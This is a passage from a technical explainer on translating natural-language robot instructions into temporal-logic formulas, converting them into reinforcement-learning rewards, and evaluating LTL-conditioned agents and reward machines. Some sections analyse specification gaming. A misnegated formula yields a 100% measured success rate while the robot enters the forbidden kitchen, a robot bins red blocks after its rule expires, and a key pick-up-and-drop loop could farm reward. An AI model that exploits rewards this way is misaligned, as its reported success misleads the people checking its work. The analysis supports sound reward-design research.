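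1. "The robot goes from the hall to the living room, then into the kitchen. Is that all right?" (∅, {l}, {k})
2. "The robot goes from the hall through the kitchen to the living room. Is that all right?" (∅, {k}, {l})

| Answer to question 1 | Answer to question 2 | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A |
| Yes | No | B |
| Yes | Yes | C |
| No | Yes | None of the three |

A user who wants to protect the kitchen floor will answer no to both questions, which selects A. A user who cares only about the route will answer yes to the first and no to the second, which selects B. Hardly anyone who says "avoid the kitchen" will approve both runs, as C does, so the questions also expose the misplaced negation in C, which passed all the automatic checks.

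The second question is worth asking even if the answer to the first is no. Only A rejects the first run, so a "no" would identify A as the right formula if the right formula were certain to be among A, B and C. But a person who answers no and then yes may mean F(l ∧ G ¬k), "get to the living room, and stay out of the kitchen from then on", which wasn't among the candidates. If so, a designer who stopped after the first answer would have trained the robot on the wrong formula, A.

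## Turning a formula into a reward the agent can learn from

Reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from numerical rewards, so a program has to convert the chosen formula into a reward. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to turn the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, attach rewards to the combined process, and run an ordinary learning algorithm on it. This is fairly simple for a task that ends. For formulas about infinite traces, one early reward scheme could favour the wrong policy, and no algorithm can have the finite-sample guarantees that exist for ordinary rewards.

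### From formula to product process

Suppose the user's answers have selected B, ¬k U l, "stay out of the kitchen until you reach the living room". The task automaton has to remember only what still matters to the verdict. We can find out what that is with progression, the step-by-step rewriting that Patel and colleagues used to check formulas against routes. After a step with label σ, B becomes

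prog(σ, l) ∨ (prog(σ, ¬k) ∧ B).

This is true in the living room, false in the kitchen, and B again anywhere else, so the automaton needs three states.

| Current state | Robot in living room | Robot in kitchen | Robot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Satisfied | Violated | Waiting |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The product process tracks the environment and the automaton together. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q is a state of the automaton. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability and the automaton moves according to the label of s′:

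P×((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Here δ is the automaton's transition table. A run starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))), so the initial state's label counts too. Some papers use L(s) instead of L(s′), which delays the automaton by one step.

Nobody has to write out these probabilities. After each step, a program runs the detectors on the new state and looks up the next q, so the agent can learn in the product process without knowing P.

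For B, the agent receives a reward of 1 when the automaton enters Satisfied and 0 at every other step, and the episode ends at Satisfied or Violated. This reward is Markov in the pair (s, q). A run earns 1 if it satisfies B and 0 if it doesn't, so without discounting, the expected return is the probability of satisfying B.

Any standard algorithm can now take over. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q((s, q), a) of the return from taking action a in (s, q) and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates the estimate:

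Q((s, q), a) ← (1 − α) Q((s, q), a) + α [r + γ max Q((s′, q′), a′)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The environment responds to an action in the same way whatever state the automaton is in. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, use this to speed up learning, by letting each observed step improve the transition estimates for every pair with the same s.

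A grid of 100 cells gives at most 300 product states for B, but longer formulas can require far more computation. Gopalan and colleagues note that computing a controller for an LTL formula takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, though it is usually faster in practice.

The timing of the reward also matters. Under A, F l ∧ G ¬k, the robot should receive its reward only at the end of a finite run, because after reaching the living room it can still violate the formula by entering the kitchen. Rewarding the robot on arrival and ending the episode there would in effect train it on B.

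### Two routes to the living room

Suppose the robot can take two routes from the hall. The short one takes 2 steps and always crosses the kitchen. The long one takes 4 steps, and with probability 0.1 the robot slips into the kitchen on the way, which doesn't delay it.

Most learning algorithms use a discount factor γ below 1, so a successful run that finishes at step n is worth γⁿ. The table uses γ = 0.95 and compares B with C, the formula with the misplaced negation.

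| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability under B | 0 | 0.9 |
| Discounted value under B | 0 | 0.733 |
| Satisfaction probability under C | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted value under C | 0.9025 | 0.8145 |

An agent trained on B takes the long route. Under C, both routes always succeed and differ only in how much the reward is discounted, so the agent learns to cross the kitchen on every run. Its measured success rate is 100%, compared with 90% for the agent trained on the right formula. A designer who looked only at the training curves would think C had worked better.

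Discounting can also mislead an agent that has the right formula. If a third route through the garden takes 10 steps and avoids the kitchen, it satisfies B with probability 1, but with γ = 0.95 it is worth only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. The agent still takes the 4-step route and enters the kitchen on a tenth of its runs. It would choose the garden route only if γ⁶ were greater than 0.9, or γ above about 0.983. If the slip probability were 0.01, γ would have to exceed about 0.998.

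The designer can't choose a safe γ without knowing something about the slips. Alur and colleagues prove more generally that, without the transition probabilities, no method can translate every LTL formula into a discounted reward machine with the same best policies.

Setting γ to 1 removes the distortion but can break the learning algorithm. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) warns that undiscounted Q-learning can get stuck at wrong values when the environment has end components, regions where the agent can stay forever. For example, suppose a robot may wait in a hall and every estimate starts at 1. Waiting leads back to the hall, whose best estimate is 1, so the estimate for waiting never falls. The robot waits forever while its estimated chance of success stays at 100%. Starting the estimates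 at 0 helps only partly, because without a discount, waiting one more step and then leaving has the same value as leaving now.

### Rewards for formulas about infinite traces

If a run enters either room, the automaton for B can determine after finitely many steps whether the run satisfies B. But no finite number of steps can show whether a run satisfies G F dock, "return to the charging dock again and again", so its automaton has to use Büchi acceptance, which requires the run to visit accepting states infinitely often.

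Some formulas need more than a deterministic Büchi automaton. For example, F G n requires the robot eventually to stay in the nursery for good, but no finite part of the trace shows whether the current stay is the final one. Sadigh and colleagues used deterministic Rabin automata, which can handle every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, and each pair consists of a good set and a bad set. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often.

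They turned this condition into a reward that is positive in the good set and negative in the bad set. Since the automaton may have several pairs, they trained a separate policy for each. Their main theorem was that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, the algorithm will find such a policy when the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

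*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed that the theorem is false. In its first counterexample, an agent on a grid of four cells must eventually stay forever in one of two safe cells and never enter a bad one. From the starting cell, the action "go" leads to the first safe cell with probability p and to the second with probability 1 − p. The right policy is to go once and then rest, which succeeds with probability 1.

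The Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each safe cell. Under the rewards for the first pair, an agent that lands in the second cell gains nothing by resting there, so it moves on and risks the bad cell. Its probability of eventually settling in the first cell is

x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

The corresponding figure for the second pair is 1/(1 + p). With p = 0.5, both policies succeed only two thirds of the time, and no choice of penalty or discount corrects this.

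Rewarding visits can also favor the wrong policy, even with a single pair and no bad set. Suppose one policy takes the robot to its dock every ten steps without fail. Another keeps it at the dock at every step with probability 0.5, and otherwise never gets it there. The first policy satisfies G F dock with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. But if the robot earns 1 per visit, its average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5 per step, so it will choose the second policy. The reward depends on how often the robot visits the dock, while the formula requires only that the visits never stop.

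Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may guess early on but is deterministic afterwards. For F G n, the guess is "from now on the robot will stay in the nursery", and any later step outside the nursery leads to a rejecting state. In the product process, the guess becomes an extra action for the agent. A wrong guess ruins the episode, but the agent can guess differently in the next one. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of automaton, on the grounds that Rabin acceptance is difficult or perhaps impossible to turn into a suitable reward.

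They also changed the reward so that each accepting transition ends the episode with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives 1 when the episode ends this way. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions ends this way with probability 1, however far apart they are, so the reliable robot now scores 1 and the gambling one 0.5.

A run with only n accepting transitions should score 0 but gets 1 − ζⁿ. With ζ = 0.99 and n = 20, the error is 0.18. The error disappears as ζ approaches 1, and Hahn and colleagues prove that for any ζ above some threshold less than 1, the best policy for this reward is also the best for the formula. ζ is high enough if (1 − ζ)f is smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final loop. If f is 20 and the gap is 0.1, any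 ζ above 0.995 is high enough. Both f and the gap depend on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know.

One of their experiments shows the effect. The agent chose between a chain that had accepting transitions but led to a dead end and a chain that had none but led to lasting success. When ζ was low, Q-learning's value estimates for the two chains were equal after 20,000 episodes. The estimate for the dead-end chain reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

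But a high ζ delays the reward. If the robot visits the dock every ten steps and ζ is 0.99, it waits about 1,000 steps on average for a reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) that this requires long training episodes. They propose a reward that arrives earlier and is equivalent to a discounted reward with an unusual discount.

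Bozkurt and colleagues give a reward of 1 − γ_B at each accepting state and discount by γ_B there, but by γ, which is closer to 1, everywhere else. As both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, each policy's value approaches the probability that it satisfies the formula. The two factors need to differ because, with both at 0.99, the reliable robot's value starting at the dock is only about 0.10, lower than the gamble's 0.5. Raising γ to 0.9999 while keeping γ_B at 0.99 increases the reliable robot's value to about 0.92.

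These schemes still leave a parameter to choose. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) avoids this by using the long-run average reward, which has no discount factor. ω-regular objectives are a class that includes everything LTL can express. Even with average reward, a Markov reward isn't enough. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise stay at home. After its one visit, the car stays home forever, so its average reward is the same as that of a car that never went. Any Markov reward that makes visiting once optimal therefore makes never visiting optimal too.

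A reward machine can remember the visit, and the paper proves that a suitable one exists for every LTL formula and every environment with finitely many states. The machine rewards the agent for staying in a loop that satisfies the formula, so how often the agent visits the dock within the loop doesn't matter. The program that builds the machine needs the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities. The agent can then learn the best policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. The proof doesn't establish how long this training takes.

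### What no learning algorithm can guarantee

Some algorithms for discounted rewards have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, the algorithm returns a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has an algorithm with this guarantee in every environment if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. The formula p ∧ X p meets this condition, but F l, G ¬k and B do not. "Reach the living room within 20 steps without entering the kitchen first" also meets it, because every run has either satisfied or violated the instruction by step 20. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm has this guarantee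 in every environment for two basic kinds of task, reaching a goal and staying safe.

The proof compares two environments that an agent can't tell apart. In both, a robot is in a small room with two sticking doors. Each time the robot tries a door, that door opens with probability p. One door leads to the living room and the other to a cellar with no way out. The living room is behind the left door in the first environment and behind the right door in the second. The task is F l. The best policy is to keep trying the correct door, which succeeds with probability 1 because the robot has unlimited time.

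Until a door opens, the robot's experience is the same in both environments, so it has no basis for choosing a door. If it settles on the left door, it succeeds with probability 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. So in at least one of the environments, its chance of having learned a near-optimal policy is at most one half.

The probability that N attempts open a door at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 attempts, this is about 1%. Even if the robot learns perfectly whenever a door opens, its chance of finding a good policy in the worse environment is at most about 50.5%. To bring the failure probability down to δ, it needs at least

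N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

attempts, which for δ = 0.1 is about 1.6 million. Whatever number of samples an algorithm proposes, a small enough p makes it insufficient. For any other formula that no fixed number of steps decides, Yang and colleagues build a similar pair of environments and label the states so that satisfying the formula amounts to getting through the right door.

This argument doesn't apply to discounted rewards because discounting makes the choice of door unimportant. With γ = 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁶, the correct door yields a return of only about 0.0001, so a robot that picks the wrong one is still within 0.01 of the best return. For F l, the same mistake reduces the satisfaction probability to zero.

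Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, including those from Sadigh's, Hahn's and Bozkurt's groups. When they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in the two-door problem, the number of samples an algorithm needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

This result is about the worst case. An agent can learn F l quickly in a house where nothing important is that rare, but it can't confirm from its data that it is in such a house, just as no amount of experience could rule out a tiny chance of slipping out of the safe room.

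### Assumptions, limits and softer formulas

The simplest response is to add a deadline, so that the formula can be judged true or false within a fixed number of steps. This works for errands, but not for tasks that should never end, such as patrols.

Another is to assume something about the environment. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the robot can rule out one-in-a-million doors. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study tasks like G F dock, with a simulator that the algorithm can query for any state and action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they need about

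1/p + B/ε²

samples for each state and action, where p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities and B (a number here, not the formula) bounds the expected time before a run settles into its final pattern. With p = 0.001, B = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is 41,000, before the constants.

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term. A robot that circles the house forever might pass its dock only once in a million laps. It still satisfies G F dock, but B doesn't measure how rare the visits are, because the robot settled into its pattern at the start. A bound on B is enough when the task is only to reach a goal. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends this kind of result to two-player games. It uses a bound on the expected distance to the target to reduce the problem to reaching the target within a fixed number of steps.

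The guarantee depends on the assumed bound being correct. If a designer assumes that p is at least 0.001 and the real value is 10⁻⁶, they probably won't be able to detect the error from the training data.

Other researchers accept guarantees that hold only in the limit. A PAC guarantee is possible when the smallest transition probability is known. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses a guess instead. Stage k takes 2⁻ᵏ as a lower bound on the smallest probability. The algorithm then collects enough samples that, if the bound is correct, it finds a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best with a failure probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ.

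For a door that opens once in a million attempts, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onwards. Later, the tolerance also becomes smaller than the gap between the optimal policies and the rest, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies. This is stronger than the 2024 result for average rewards, which shows only that the policies' values converge.

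It doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because the stage at which the policies become optimal depends on the unknown environment, and the user never learns that the policies have reached it.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, get a guarantee in the limit from something close to plain Q-learning with γ = 1. They require that the agent can't stay forever anywhere except in final states, which excludes the waiting robot. The expected time to the end of a run then replaces the discount factor in their proof. Their method stores one estimate per state and action, whereas earlier methods with such guarantees also had to store transition probabilities. On a standard set of benchmarks, it converged to the best value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the previous best method. Merging each waiting area into a single state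 makes an environment meet their requirement, but an agent in an unknown building would first have to find those areas.

The remaining option is to change what the formula means. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a PAC guarantee exists whenever the distant future has little effect on the score. More exactly, for every ε there must be a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. If a single reward of 1 is discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, H = 90 is enough for ε = 0.01. G safe fails this condition because one unsafe step, however late, changes the score from 1 to 0.

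Discounted reward machines, GLTL, and Bozkurt and colleagues' objective with fixed discount factors all meet this condition. The guarantee then applies to the softened objective, so a robot at the two doors can be nearly optimal for it and still end up in the cellar.

### Why the robot put a red block in the bin

Gopalan and colleagues saw a drawback of this softening in their 2018 simulation. A robot scanned a table where new blocks kept appearing and had to put every block except the red ones in a bin. With a discount factor of 0.99, it left the red blocks alone at first but picked one up after about 5 to 10 blocks had appeared. It kept binning the non-red blocks even when most blocks were red.

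At 0.99, each GLTL operator has a 1% chance of expiring at each step. Once "always" has expired without a violation, the robot's actions can no longer affect whether the formula counts as satisfied, so the robot has no reason to avoid picking up a red block. Its actions also stop mattering if an "eventually" inside the formula expires before its condition is met and the formula counts as violated.

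A single operator with a 1% chance of expiring at each step lasts 100 steps on average and has an 18% chance of expiring within 20. The robot's formula had three temporal operators, each of which could expire separately, which may be why the robot began to fail after so few blocks. Gopalan and colleagues also attribute the failure to expiry, and note that the robot became more likely to take a red block as more blocks appeared.

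They suggest raising the discount factor, which increases planning time. At 0.999, an operator lasts 1,000 steps on average, so the robot would behave correctly for longer, but the rule would still lapse eventually. Late steps hardly affect the score, which gives GLTL its finite-sample guarantee but also meant that the robot lost little by breaking the rule late in a run. A short test with three or four blocks would probably have missed the problem. Anyone who uses GLTL for a standing prohibition should test the agent for several times the average lifetime of the formula's operators.

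## Training agents that follow new instructions

A robot trained on the product process for ¬k U l learns to follow only one instruction. Sending it to the study instead of the living room requires a new automaton and more training, which is impractical for a robot that takes spoken commands. Researchers therefore train a single policy π(a | s, φ) that receives both the environment's state s and the formula φ. They train it on many random tasks, then test it on new formulas without further training ("zero-shot").

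The hard part is representing the agent's progress through the task in the policy's input. With one formula, the automaton's states can be numbered, and the agent learns what to do in each. With many formulas, state 2 might mean "head for the living room" in one automaton and "stay in the nursery" in another. The policy therefore needs a description of what the agent still has to do, and tasks that call for similar behaviour should have similar descriptions.

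### Rewriting the formula along the way

LTL2Action, a system from 2021, uses the formula itself as the description. As Abate and colleagues explain, each training episode follows these steps:

1. Draw a random formula.
2. After every action, use the current label to rewrite the formula by progression, so that it expresses only what the agent still has to do.
3. Turn the rewritten formula into a list of numbers with a graph neural network, which processes the formula's tree structure, and give the numbers to the policy along with the environment's state.
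4. Pay a reward of 1 if the formula becomes true.

Suppose the instruction is "go to the nursery and then the dock, and stay out of the kitchen until you get there", which translates to ¬k U (n ∧ (¬k U d)). When the robot reaches the nursery, the formula becomes ¬k U d. The agent may well have practised this remaining part, even if it has never seen the full instruction.

The reward in step 4 does not work for tasks that never finish. Once the agent reaches the living room, F l ∧ G ¬k becomes G ¬k, which never becomes true, so an agent trained on this version of the kitchen order would get no reward however well it behaved. The network also has to learn by trial and error what the temporal operators mean, which Jackermeier and colleagues consider the method's main drawback.

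### Following paths through the automaton

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, describe a task by the routes through its automaton that lead to success. Each route becomes a sequence

σ = ((A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻), …),

where Aᵢ⁺ contains the labels that complete step i and Aᵢ⁻ the labels to avoid in the meantime. The nursery order has one route: reach n while avoiding k, then reach d while avoiding k.

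The agent trains on random sequences instead of formulas, starting with single destinations and moving on to longer sequences. It gets +1 for completing a sequence and −1 for hitting a label it should avoid. Besides the policy, it learns a value function V(s, σ), which estimates how well it would do on sequence σ from state s.

When a new formula arrives, a program builds the automaton and lists every route from the current state to an accepting loop. The agent follows the route with the highest value until the automaton changes state, then chooses again. If the instruction is "go to the living room or the study, but never enter the kitchen", there are two routes, and the agent can pick the study because the way to the living room passes too close to the kitchen. This design can also handle tasks that never end, such as a patrol, which an accepting loop can represent. Jackermeier and Abate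 discount every step, so the agent may give up some reliability for speed, which they accept because they think efficiency matters in practice.

In 2024 tests on 16 complex formulas, DeepLTL succeeded on 86% to 100% of runs, depending on the formula. LTL2Action succeeded on 7% to 100% and did not beat DeepLTL on any formula. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because newer systems handle much larger formulas.

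DeepLTL's weakness is that it has to build the whole automaton and list every route before it can act. Abate and colleagues tested it on a family of tasks whose automata averaged 1,072 states, and it failed to choose any action within ten minutes. The number of routes seems to matter more than the number of states, because DeepLTL also timed out on a family averaging 38 states but handled one averaging 83.

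Their own system, SemLTL, builds each automaton state only when the agent reaches it. It uses a construction that labels every state with the formulas the agent still has to satisfy, and computes numerical features from those labels. One feature, called trueness, replaces each temporal part of the formula with a yes-or-no variable and measures what fraction of the possible assignments make the formula true. Here is how it works on the kitchen order, F l ∧ G ¬k:

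- At the start there are two variables, and one of the four assignments works, so the trueness is 0.25.
- Entering the living room leaves G ¬k, with a trueness of 0.5.
- Entering the kitchen makes the formula false, with a trueness of 0.

The policy therefore receives +0.25 for the living room and −0.25 for the kitchen. For the formula with the misplaced negation, F l ∧ ¬G k, the kitchen's value would be 0. Trueness is only a rough guide, since F k ∧ G ¬k also scores 0.25 even though no trace can satisfy it.

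On the family with 1,072-state automata, SemLTL succeeded in 91% of runs and LTL2Action in 12%. SemLTL built only about seven automaton states per run. On small formulas, it did about as well as DeepLTL.

StructLTL, by Jackermeier and colleagues, keeps DeepLTL's routes but describes each step with a short logical formula instead of a list of labels. With four propositions, for example, a ∧ ¬c replaces the list {a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}. In a simulated warehouse, they trained agents on combinations of at most two propositions and tested them on combinations of three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL. StructLTL still has to list the routes, so SemLTL is probably the better choice for very large formulas.

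### When the nearest subgoal is a trap

A simpler design gives the policy only the next subgoal. Suppose the instruction is "fetch a cup, then go to the dock", or F(cup ∧ F dock). One cup is in the pantry, 3 steps away, but the pantry door locks behind the robot. Another cup is on the hall table, which is 8 steps away and 5 steps from the dock.

| | Pantry cup | Hall cup |
|---|---|---|
| Value of reaching the cup (γ = 0.95) | 0.857 | 0.663 |
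| Value of the whole task | 0 | 0.513 |

An agent that considers only the cup goes to the pantry and never reaches the dock. The agent chooses badly even though the formula and the detectors are correct.

Abate and colleagues built a similar trap with one-way conveyor belts. Two rooms each contain a parcel, but one also has a hammer and the other a wrench. The task is either to get a parcel and then a hammer, or a parcel and then a wrench, with equal probability. An agent that sees only "get a parcel" can't tell which room to enter, so it succeeds at most half the time. SemLTL quickly learned to choose correctly. Without its second feature, which measures how useful each proposition will be once another has occurred, its success rate was also 50%.

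There is still a case for taking one subgoal at a time, and *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) makes it with a system called GenZ-LTL. The number of possible subgoals grows exponentially with the number of propositions, so a policy that has to handle all of them is hard to train. With only one subgoal active, the system can reduce the robot's sensor readings to two sets of distances, one to the thing it must reach and one to the nearest thing it must avoid. GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint, since a robot that enters the kitchen too early can no longer satisfy ¬k U l. If the robot takes too long over a subgoal, it switches to another. Switching helps when a subgoal turns out to be unreachable, but in the pantry it would come too late.

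Jackermeier and colleagues tested both approaches in an environment where a robot moves between coloured zones, and entering a purple zone makes every green zone disappear. Three of the eight finite tasks required planning ahead.

| System | Five other tasks | Three tasks that need planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 18–91% | 28–35% |
| DeepLTL | 85–96% | 78–89% |
| GenZ-LTL | 92–100% | 49–65% |
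| StructLTL | 93–99% | 92–94% |

GenZ-LTL matched StructLTL on the other five tasks and finished them in fewer steps, so an average over all eight would hide the problem with the first three. Pursuing one subgoal at a time therefore works well if completing one can't interfere with the next, but a designer has to know in advance whether that is true of the environment.

### Reusing skills the agent already has

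*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) trains an agent on a set of formulas and then cuts its policies into reusable skills. Each skill is labelled with the automaton transition it causes and the condition it maintains until then. "Reach the living room" and "reach the living room without entering the kitchen" are therefore different skills. The system runs each policy repeatedly from every starting state to estimate how often it causes each transition.

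For a new formula, the system builds the automaton, deletes every transition that no skill can safely achieve, and looks for a path through the remaining transitions. It then runs the skill most likely to achieve the next transition on such a path. If that skill makes no progress, the system discards it and tries another, stopping when none are left.

Suppose an agent in a Minecraft-like world has learned to collect an axe and to collect wood, as separate tasks. The new order is to collect wood, but to stay away from it until the agent has the axe:

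F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe).

The agent might pass through the wood on its way to the axe, so the system does not start the task. This failure is useful because the user learns that the agent lacks a skill before anything goes wrong.

After training on 50 formulas, the system completed over 90% of 500 new ones without violating a safety constraint. It also ran on a four-legged robot that fetched and delivered household objects. But the system can fall into the pantry trap, because it chooses a skill by its chance of achieving the next transition and does not account for where the robot will end up.

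### Learning the detectors from labelled runs

All the systems so far start with a formula and assume correct detectors. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, by Li and colleagues, replaces the hand-built detectors with learned ones. It takes a fixed set of recorded runs, with the true propositions marked at each step, and a task written as a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards on its transitions. The system trains a classifier to detect the propositions, then uses the classifier's output to run the reward machine and generate rewards during the agent's training. The researchers wrote the reward machines, so there was no translation to verify.

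A robot arm that moves at random will almost never open a drawer and lift a box, so it needs a reward for getting closer. The system learns from the recordings how close each state is to making each proposition true or false. It then combines these estimates, taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", so n propositions need only 2n estimates. The minimum can overstate how close an agent is to satisfying two propositions together. For example, an agent near a red circle and a green triangle is close to "red" and close to "triangle", but it may be far from the red triangle.

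They tested the system in GeoGrid, a grid with coloured shapes, and in a simulation of an arm with two drawers and three boxes. The GeoGrid recordings came from random movement, and no recording of the arm involved more than one box. For comparison, they trained networks to imitate the recorded behaviour or to predict the reward for a whole task directly.

| Task | Best recorded run | Best comparison system | Ground-Compose-Reinforce |
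|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three triangles in order | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Repeat that circuit as often as possible | 3 | 0.04 | 5.36 |
| Hold up the red box (reward per step) | 736 | 0 | 1,538 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |

The system also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed this. Without the extra rewards for getting closer, it scored zero on the arm tasks in the table.

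### Having a language model write the reward machine

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sentence and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o writes the reward machine, the Python code for the detectors, and a short description of each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the result and GPT-4o revises it, for several rounds. During training, the policy receives an embedding of the current state's description, so what it learns about blue keys can help it with red ones.

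The paper compares the resulting agents with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, an agent that earned a bonus for exploring, and a language model that chose actions directly. On three long puzzles in a grid world called MiniGrid, only the agents with reward machines made any progress, and they reached nearly the maximum reward. In Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft, the agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the same algorithm without a reward machine made almost no progress. There is less evidence that the agents can follow new instructions. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third made of similar steps. Most of the results are learning curves averaged over three training runs.

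These comparisons somewhat favour ARM-FM because its agents received intermediate rewards and the ordinary agents mostly didn't. The process was also not fully automatic, despite its name.

| Tasks | Who checked or corrected the machine |
|---|---|
| MiniGrid, finding a key and opening a door | A person confirmed that it was right |
| MiniGrid, unlocking a door and picking up a box | A person pointed out that the agent might drop the key |
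| MiniGrid, searching rooms off a corridor | A person asked for more intermediate rewards |
| Craftium | No human correction |
| Robot arm | A person rescaled the rewards, because the arm grasped objects and then stopped |
| 1,000 tasks in another grid world | A language model, with no human correction |

The dropped key shows what a missing transition can do. Without it, the machine would go on treating the agent as if it held the key. The corrected machine pays 0.1 for picking up the key and takes 0.1 away for losing it. If losing it cost nothing, the agent could earn rewards forever by picking the key up and dropping it. (With discounting, the corrected loop still earns a little, because the loss comes after the gain, so the final reward has to be large enough to outweigh it.)

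The language model's judgments of the 1,000 machines deserve some caution because the judge was a Qwen model, as was one of the models it rated highly. The Craftium result is more convincing because nobody corrected the machine, and the environment records whether the agent has mined a diamond, so a faulty machine couldn't have inflated the score.

### Checking propositions from images

ARM-FM's detectors are programs, which need access to the right facts about the environment. *RM-VLM* uses images instead. A language model writes the propositions and reward machines from the task descriptions, and a vision-language model then judges from recorded images whether each proposition holds. In the experiments, Gemma-4-31B did both jobs. Because the judgements about images can be wrong, the system keeps a probability for each machine state. The system also uses facts about the world to correct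 mistakes, so a report that a locked drawer is open can't advance the task.

The researchers trained agents on recorded runs from a simulated robot arm, a first-person 3D room and GeoGrid, using 1,000 to 5,000 runs for each. They compared their system with one that copied the recorded behaviour and two that used the vision-language model to judge the whole task at once. Their system did best on all 12 tasks. The last column below gives the results when they replaced the model's labels with the true ones.

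| Task | Best comparison system | Model's labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| Arm: open the drawer and window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Arm: close and lock the drawer and window | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| 3D room: collect three balls in order, never a box | 18% | 56% | 58% |

The detectors' labels were 99.6% accurate in GeoGrid but only 59.0% accurate for "the window is fully open". The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been 63.9% accurate. When the system treated every label as correct instead of keeping probabilities, success at opening the drawer and window fell from 98% to 59%.

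Of 120 generated machines, 114 gave the same results as expert-written versions on every trace, and the other six were malformed. However, the researchers trained the agents with the expert-written propositions and machines, so the success rates above don't include the effect of translation errors.

### Finding out which step failed

A success rate of 55% could come from a wrong formula, unreliable detectors or a poorly trained policy. A tester can tell these causes apart by scoring the same runs in three ways: with the agent's own detectors, with true labels but the same formula or machine, and by asking a person whether the agent followed the instruction.

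| Agent's own score | Score with true labels | Person's verdict | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Failed | Translation |
| High | Low | Failed | Detection |
| Low | Low | Failed | Policy, missed detections or an impossible task |

An agent trained on F l ∧ ¬G k, the kitchen formula with the misplaced negation, would belong in the first row. Li and colleagues found an example of the second row among their comparison systems, where the arm trained on a learned model of the whole reward scored high under that model but almost nothing under the true labels.

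The third row needs another experiment, because when detectors miss a success, the agent also loses the reward it should learn from. The tester can retrain the agent with true labels, as *RM-VLM* did. This raised the success rate from 53% to 97% for closing and locking, but only from 56% to 58% for collecting balls. Closing and locking therefore needs better detectors, which would hardly help with collecting balls. The fault there must lie in the policy, the recorded runs it learned from or the robot's limited view.

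Testing translation takes less compute, because a program can compare a generated machine with a trusted one without training anything. If six of 120 machines are malformed, about 5% of instructions will fail before the robot moves, unless the system detects the error and tries again.

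## What a correctly translated formula leaves out

Even if the translation is right, the detectors never fail, and training has found a policy with the highest possible satisfaction probability, the robot can still behave badly, because every trace that satisfies the formula counts as equally good. If breaking something makes success slightly faster or more certain, and the formula doesn't mention it, training will favour breaking it.

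### Conditions nobody stated

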